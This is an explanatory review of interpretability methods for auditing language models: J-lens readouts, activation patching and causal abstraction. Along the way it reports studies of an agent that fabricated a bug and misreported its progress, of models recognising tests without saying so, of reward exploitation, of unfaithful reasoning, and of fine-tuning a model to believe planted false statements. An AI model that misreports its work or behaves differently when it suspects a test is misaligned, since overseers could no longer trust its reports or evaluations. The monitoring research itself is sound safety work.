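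A training experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 followed up a readout with an intervention. Researchers fine-tuned Haiku to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more common in the readouts. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same removal left the original Haiku at 0.25, so it didn't make every model less honest. But the original model had less of this content to remove, and the removal may have made it harder for the trained model to write an honest admission.

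### Automated audits

The J-lens takes little compute to run, but reading its lists by hand is slow. For evaluation awareness, Gurnee and colleagues reduced the readout to a single score, the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with a method based on natural-language autoencoders, which generate descriptions of hidden states. Among about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6, that method had flagged 198 where the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. The J-lens score was higher for the flagged position in about 85% of pairs, each made up of one of the 198 and one from a sample of the unflagged positions.

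This agreement is good but not enough for an alarm. The flagged positions make up only 0.2% of the total, so with the hit rate and false-alarm rate from the second calculation, only about 3% of alarms would match a flagged position. The score does respond to relevant changes. It rose when the researchers steered Opus towards representing a situation as a test, and it fell on all 11 sets of evaluation prompts when they rewrote the prompts to look more like real use. The decrease was statistically significant on eight sets.

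In a more ambitious experiment, an auditing agent, itself a copy of Opus 4.6, used interpretability tools to judge 18 claims about what the model had represented in six transcripts. The agent received the transcripts and could query a tool at any token position. Depending on the condition, the tool returned the top 25 J-lens words from one layer, features from a sparse autoencoder, or a description from a natural-language autoencoder. A language model scored each answer out of ten, with five points for correctness and five for the quality of the evidence.

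The J-lens agent did about as well as the natural-language agent on four of the six transcripts. It scored much lower on the other two, with 4.5 against 10.0 on a transcript about exploiting a reward and 6.0 against 9.9 on one where the model switched languages. It did modestly better than the sparse-autoencoder agent on four claims and worse on one.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key rests on a potentially unreliable tool. Human analysts had established the "correct" answers in an earlier study that used natural-language autoencoders, so the natural-language agent's near-perfect scores partly reflect the method's consistency with its own earlier results. In the language-switching transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the key, the model already represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka".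 The J-lens agent found no Russian-related words there and answered that it did not. The agent lost points for this, but its answer was right if the early Russian representation was an error by the autoencoder.

The experiment also gave the agents claims to assess, so it didn't test how well a tool helps to find hypotheses, which is what Nanda expects the J-lens to be good for. All three conditions included a tool, so the scores don't show how many claims an agent could have judged from the transcript alone.

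### What an absent word shows

An auditor may also want to draw a conclusion from a word that is missing from a readout. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to create a model that believes any statement placed in a special tag in its prompt. Such a model would be useful for audits because an auditor could make it believe it was not being evaluated. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false statements, with each document preceded by a tag containing its statement. They then tested the model on new false statements, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. On simple questions, the model answered as if the new statements were true 86% of the time, up from 9% before fine-tuning.

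The model could be going along with the statement without believing it. To check, Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in J-lens readouts from the middle layers. A false statement in the tag made these words much more prominent in the original Qwen, but in the fine-tuned model they were no more prominent than for true statements. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model isn't treating the statement as false internally.

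A word's absence from the readout is evidence that the model doesn't represent a concept only if the lens would have listed the word had the model represented it. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that there is a 50% chance that the model represents a statement as false. If the lens lists falsity words 80% of the time when the model does and 5% of the time when it doesn't, their absence lowers that probability to 17%. If the lens lists them only 10% of the time when the model does, their absence lowers it only to 49%.

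The study gives good reasons to think the lens can detect falsity in Qwen. It detected falsity in the original model, and also in models that the researchers had fine-tuned to believe one false fact, when those models processed a different false fact. But the fine-tuning on tagged statements may have changed this. The training documents asserted false statements without hedging or any hint of the truth. That trains the model not to say "false" after a tag, which should lower the J-lens score even if the model still represents the falsity in another form. Claude's readouts similarly ranked "past" far down the list on past-tense sentences. The researchers also used a lens fitted on the original model, which may fit the fine-tuned one less well.

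Two other results support this concern. The fine-tuned models also had lower falsity scores than the original on untagged false statements, although the training was meant to change how they treat tagged ones. A low score also didn't guarantee a firm belief. The model trained on tags scored about as low on tagged statements as models trained on one specific fact, but it gave up its claims more readily when a user pushed back.

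Auditors would need a model that believes statements about its own situation, and Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that theirs does. In early trials on scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, the tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

### Predicting unfaithful reasoning

A monitor that makes accurate predictions can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what its words mean. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the J-lens to detect unfaithful reasoning, written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer.

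The method starts with pairs of reasoning texts for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful. It divides each text into five stages and finds the average difference between the faithful and unfaithful hidden states at each stage and layer. The J-lens vectors closest to these differences belonged to words such as "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new text, the method measures how closely the hidden states align with these vectors and how the alignment changes. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to predict whether the text is faithful.

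Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on faithful texts and on unfaithful ones, so guessing gives 50%. Across five datasets, the detector's balanced accuracy averaged 74.9% with Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 65.5% and 64.4% for the best alternatives. With Llama, it ranged from 88% on a dataset built around misleading hints to 62% on biomedical questions.

When Wang and colleagues trained the detector on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another, its accuracy fell from about 72% to about 64% or 65%. This is 88% to 90% of the original accuracy, but guessing would achieve about 69% of it, so the detector lost roughly a third of its margin over guessing.

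The researchers ran finished reasoning texts, most of them written by other models, through Qwen or Llama and read the hidden states there. The detector therefore usually picks up how one model represents another model's text. It could still be a good monitor, but it can't show how the model that wrote the text reached its answer.

In the dataset with misleading hints, the label depends on whether the text admits to relying on the hint, which a reader can often tell from the text alone. The language models used as judges did poorly on this dataset, at 58% and 43%, but they had only seven or eight billion parameters. A stronger judge might match the detector without using hidden states.

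It is also unclear how much the J-lens contributes. The hidden-state probes in the main comparison each read one layer at one token, while the detector uses many layers and the whole text. Running the same classifier with random directions in place of the J-lens vectors would show how much of the improvement comes from the J-lens.

Wang and colleagues take the stronger alignment with the vectors for "provided" and "assess" in faithful texts to mean that the reasoning stays grounded in the question. The classifier's accuracy doesn't validate this interpretation, because it would be just as high if those vectors picked up a difference in writing style. They recommend treating the readouts as diagnostic tools rather than ground truth, and propose steering models towards faithful reasoning as future work. If pushing a model's hidden states towards "assess" increased how often its output disclosed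 that it had followed a hint, that would be some evidence that the direction affects faithfulness as well as predicting it.

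## What a claim about a mechanism has to show

A direction that predicts unfaithful reasoning may have no effect on it, so claims about prediction need different evidence from claims about cause. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general way to match evidence to claims, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. It has three ascending levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

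### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The paper's running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Let $h$ be a hidden state, and let $y$ indicate whether the model refuses.

A layer's activations $h$ are associated with a behavior $y$, such as refusal, if knowing $h$ helps to predict $y$, or $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. A researcher can establish this just by observing the model, and can then say that refusal is decodable from that layer. The association doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer might cause both the pattern in $h$ and the refusal.

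An intervention claim describes what happens when the researcher sets the state to a chosen value $\tilde h$, which Pearl writes as $do(h := \tilde h)$. If the probability of refusal under the intervention, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, differs from the normal refusal rate, changing the state changes refusal on the tested prompts. Other mechanisms may also produce refusals, and the edit may fail on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

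A counterfactual claim is about one event that has already happened. For example, after a model has complied with a particular harmful request, a researcher might claim that it would have refused if $h$ had been different.

Joshi and colleagues classify the logit lens, like probes, as a source of associational evidence. A J-lens readout is also associational, because computing it changes nothing in the run. A readout therefore can't establish that Claude uses "spider" here, which is a claim one level above association.

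Researchers can test some counterfactual claims about neural networks by rerunning the same prompt through the same weights with one vector changed. A doctor can't run the equivalent test, which would mean both giving a patient a drug and withholding it at the same moment. Some researchers consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, because answering them requires a model of what would have stayed the same, but this seems too pessimistic for a claim like "If this vector had replaced that one, the answer would have been '6'", which is easy to check. "If Claude had not identified a spider, it would have answered differently" is much harder to check, because many edits fit that description. A researcher could ablate one direction, replace the whole hidden state or rewrite the prompt, and each might produce a different answer.

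To estimate how often claims exceed their evidence, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 annotate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, with some human checking. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. Typically, researchers had patched activations and then described what they found as "the circuit", which suggests there is only one.

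The percentage is uncertain, because seven language models applying the same written rules to the same claims produced rates from 34% to 66%. The rules also class "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist in the same paper classes it as associational. A researcher could therefore train a probe, follow the checklist in writing that the model "encodes" a concept, and still overstate the result by two levels under the rules. Joshi and colleagues caution that the results don't show that the underlying findings are unreliable. Their inconsistent classification of "encodes" is better evidence of the problem than the percentage. The safest remedy is to describe what the researcher did to the model and what happened.

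### Sufficient without being necessary

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the direction of the patch to distinguish two of the claims an intervention can support. Both directions require a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

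Suppose a model can reach "8" by two routes. Component A identifies the animal and looks up its number of legs, and component B associates "webs" directly with "8". In the table, 1 means a component supports "8" and 0 means it doesn't.

| Run | A | B | Output if either is enough (A or B) | Output if both are needed (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | Not 8 | Not 8 |
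| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 8 | Not 8 |
| Clean, with A disrupted | 0 | 1 | 8 | Not 8 |

In the "or" circuit, A is sufficient for "8" but not necessary. A researcher who only disrupted A would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. In the "and" circuit, A is necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who only restored A would also see no change and might make the same mistake. Lincroft and colleagues tell their non-expert readers that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else. The "and" circuit is a counterexample, because A carries relevant information but restoring it alone changes nothing.

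A coordinate swap removes one concept and inserts another at once, so it is easy to misread as a test of necessity. Suppose the direct route from "webs" adds 1 to the logit for "8", and the animal route adds 3 to the logit for whichever number fits the animal in the hidden state.

| Edit | Logit for "8" | Logit for "6" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Swap "spider" for "ant" | 1 | 3 | 6 |
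| Remove "spider" | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The swap succeeds even though the model would have answered "8" without "spider". The swap shows that the model uses the animal represented in its hidden state, but not that the model needed "spider" to answer "8" or that the animal was its only route to that answer.

Looking only at the model's top answer also hides the direct route's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between two logits, which here goes from +4 in favour of "8" to −2 after the swap. Without the direct route's contribution, it would have gone from +3 to −3. Probabilities are less suitable for this because adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

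A sufficient component may also perform only the last step of a computation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output from the clean prompt is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already includes the head's contribution. Restoring only the head's output fails because "Peace" is still missing, so a researcher who tested only for sufficiency would find the neuron and miss the head.

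The choice of prompts limits what patching can show. Patching between a spider prompt and an ant prompt can identify where the model distinguishes the animals, but not what makes it answer with a number, because both prompts require one.

### Testing a whole mechanism

The claim that a model uses a two-step lookup implies predictions about every stage, and testing one variable checks only some of them. The proposed algorithm can be written as $A = f(x)$ and $N = g(A)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $A$ is the animal it describes and $N$ is the number of legs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory for comparing such an algorithm with a network. The researcher assigns each variable to some part of the hidden states, then checks whether changing that part has the same effect on the network as changing the variable has on the algorithm.

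The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a prompt $x$ but replaces the part assigned to the animal, $h_A$, with its value from another prompt, $x'$. If the algorithm is right, then

$$\text{answer}\big(x,\; h_A \leftarrow h_A(x')\big) = g(f(x')).$$

The answer should be "6" if $x'$ describes an ant and should stay "8" if it describes a scorpion, even though the animal has changed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. A researcher can repeat the test for every variable in the algorithm and for several variables at once.

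Agreement of this kind doesn't necessarily show where each variable is in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes an exact match between two models under corresponding interventions from a constructive abstraction, which also assigns each variable its own separate part of the network. A claim that "spider" lies along a particular direction at layer 20 requires a constructive abstraction.

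Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a proposed mechanism by replacing activations from one prompt with activations from others. If the mechanism is right, some differences between prompts don't matter, so some of these replacements should leave the behaviour unchanged. The researcher makes all of those replacements and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that judges whether parentheses are balanced.

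To test the two-step account of the spider prompt, a researcher could take the state that carries the animal from a prompt about the creature that frightened Little Miss Muffet, and take everything outside the proposed route from unrelated prompts. If the direct route from "webs" normally contributes to "8", these replacements should remove its contribution and lower the logit for "8". The researcher would then detect a route that the swap had missed.

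Researchers don't agree on a single list of requirements, but their proposals overlap. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for a circuit combines four results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provides statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Requiring minimality is stricter than usual practice. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit.

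All these tests need a hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of causal abstraction, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses might miss structure that is there. A readout can supply a hypothesis. For example, "spider" in a J-lens list suggests a variable and a range of layers for an interchange test.

### When several mechanisms pass

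Even if a proposed mechanism passes every test, other mechanisms might pass them too. For example, exclusive or (XOR) returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They then searched the network for matches to two candidate algorithms and found 159 with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for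 each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to language models. They argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale has to show that it does. That is fair, but it is equally hard to infer from a six-neuron network how many explanations would fit a model trained on a wide range of tasks.

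In the spider prompt, the variable that the swap changes could represent the animal or a category such as "things with eight legs". Swapping "spider" for "ant" should give "6" in both cases. Asking whether the animal has wings would help distinguish them, since a leg category can't determine the answer. The France swap passed a test of this kind, because the same swap changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Asking more varied questions rules out more alternatives but rarely leaves only one.

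### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction requires a mapping between a network's hidden states and an algorithm's variables, but its basic definition doesn't limit the mapping's complexity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a limit, and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, which makes causal abstraction trivial as a test.

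Two of the assumptions explain most of the result. One is that every input gives a different hidden state, so the state contains enough information to recover the whole input. The other is that every layer has, for each possible output, a hidden state that produces it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and substitute a hidden state that produces that answer. This makes the network appear to follow the algorithm even though the mapping did the computation.

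Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such mappings in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a complicated non-linear mapping, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. The same approach also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

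The test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared during training. Accuracy was low when the mapping was trained on one set of names and tested on another. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. Testing on held-out names would therefore have exposed the false match, although passing such a test wouldn't prove a match was genuine.

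Another defence is to allow only simple mappings. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, roughly in line with its ability to do the task. Using them assumes that models store information linearly. This is reasonable, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks do so. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings link unrelated features into a false causal pathway, for example one in which the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

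The J-lens vectors come from an average over unrelated texts and are not trained to make a particular swap succeed. A successful J-lens swap is therefore less open to Sutter and colleagues' objection than a match found by training a mapping on the task. However, the researcher still chooses the words, the layers and the strength of the edit, and can overfit through those choices.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on four tasks and five models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains how the benchmark scores methods in its two tracks. In the first, a method ranks a model's components by importance, and the score measures how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. In the second, a method has to locate a variable that the task specifies, and the score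 depends on whether changing the variable at that location changes the model's behaviour as expected.

Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the desired effect to train a linear mapping, was best at locating variables. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. In the later shared task, non-linear methods improved the results substantially, but Sutter and colleagues' experiments make that improvement hard to interpret. The non-linear methods may have found variables that linear ones miss, or the mappings themselves may account for more of the improvement.

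The benchmark measures progress at finding known variables, not at discovering unknown ones. It also doesn't score ranked lists of words, so it could evaluate a lens only on the directions or locations the lens supplies for the interventions.

### Five claims and their minimum evidence

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to justify each of five claims, along with a sentence about the spider prompt reworded to fit each claim. These sentences are templates, and a researcher would have to run the tests before using them.

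| Claim | Minimum evidence | The sentence about the spider prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The word is decodable | The lens ranks the word high on prompts that call for the concept and lower on matched prompts that don't | "At intermediate layers, the J-lens ranks 'spider' higher when the prompt describes a spider than when it describes another animal." |
| The concept is represented | The result holds across different wordings and excludes close associates, and changing the direction has the predicted effect in at least one task | "The state distinguishes spiders from webs and insects, and Claude treats this direction as standing for a spider in at least one task." |
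| It is used here | Changing the concept on this prompt changes the answer as predicted, and control edits don't | "On this prompt, replacing 'spider' with 'ant' changes Claude's answer from '8' to '6', and comparable edits to unrelated words don't." |
| It is used generally | The same edit works on held-out prompts with new wordings and new concepts, at a stated rate | "On held-out questions about animals' legs, replacing the animal changes the answer to match in a stated share of cases." |
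| This is the algorithm | Interventions on every proposed step have the predicted effects, replacing everything else leaves the behaviour intact, and named rivals fail | "Claude identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs, and a direct association between 'webs' and '8' can't account for the results." |

The row for "represented" is the most open to dispute. Joshi and colleagues reserve the word for a variable that has a causal role in the model's computation. Requiring an effect in at least one task is a workable compromise. Requiring one in every task would be too strict, because Claude can represent a passage as Spanish without using that representation to continue the passage. If no effect were required, "represented" would mean the same as "decodable". "Represented" comes below "used here" because the effect can come from a different task.

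Even the last row supports only the claim that the algorithm passed the tests and the named alternatives failed them. Given Méloux and colleagues' results, "an algorithm that fits every intervention we tried" is usually more accurate than "the algorithm".

In every row, the researcher should choose the target word, the layers and the criterion for success before looking at the test results. Suppose someone tries ten pairs of words over 20 ranges of layers, and each combination has a 1% chance of producing the predicted answer by accident. If the 200 attempts are independent, the chance of at least one accidental success is about 87%, compared with 1% for a single combination fixed in advance. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for a circuit, from confirmatory patching, which tests one. Trying 200 combinations is a good way to explore, as long as the confirmation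 uses different prompts.

The test prompts have to cover different cases from the prompts used to choose the layers. If a researcher chose the layers using prompts about spiders, ants and dogs, rewording those prompts would test very little, and prompts about crabs and ostriches would be a better test. Sutter and colleagues' mapping failed only when the names were new, so a test that reused the old names would have missed the failure. The written claim should be as narrow as the test. Joshi and colleagues recommend listing the alternative explanations that the evidence doesn't rule out, along with the models, languages and tasks that the claim covers.

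### Judging a tool by its results

All this takes a lot of work, and some researchers doubt that it's usually worth doing. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, Nanda and others proposed a pragmatic approach to interpretability in 2025, in which researchers judge a method by its measurable success on proxy tasks, chosen so that progress on them helps with some ultimate goal. On this view, understanding the model's internals is valuable when it improves those results, but it isn't the standard of success.

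For monitoring, accurate prediction is often enough. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of fabricated progress reports, with a 1% false-alarm rate, on new transcripts from the model in use. Someone using it to choose which transcripts a person should read doesn't need to know whether it detects deception, a writing style or some unidentified feature. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of probes in production as an example of careful wording. In that study, Kramár and colleagues claimed that the probes worked as part of a system and made no claim about how the model computes.

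The same reasoning applies to steering. If a team wants a model to write more politely, it can measure politeness and side effects directly, and a steering direction that works through an unusual pathway is still useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that part of the dispute over interpretability illusions was about such goals. A patch that misrepresents the model's normal mechanism may still predict and control its behaviour.

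Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy may not carry over to the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed, and argue that the original data did not determine which features should generalise. A pragmatist can reasonably answer that a broader test would have found the same failure. Causal evidence is also limited by the data used, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the kinds of prompts tested. Knowing a mechanism helps most by suggesting where a tool will fail before anyone has collected examples of the failure.

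The pragmatic reply therefore holds when the outcome can be measured, the readout is used on cases like those it was tested on, and someone keeps checking the error rates. Screening transcripts, ranking them for review and generating hypotheses usually meet these conditions. The reply is much weaker when nobody can label the outcome, as with a concealed motive, or when further training may have changed how the hidden states relate to the behaviour.

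Predictive accuracy is not enough when the question is why a model behaves as it does. An auditor may need to know whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 declines to blackmail because it objects to blackmail or because it recognises a test. Under either explanation, the model would behave well in any evaluation it recognises, so a monitor could predict its behaviour there perfectly without helping the auditor choose between them.
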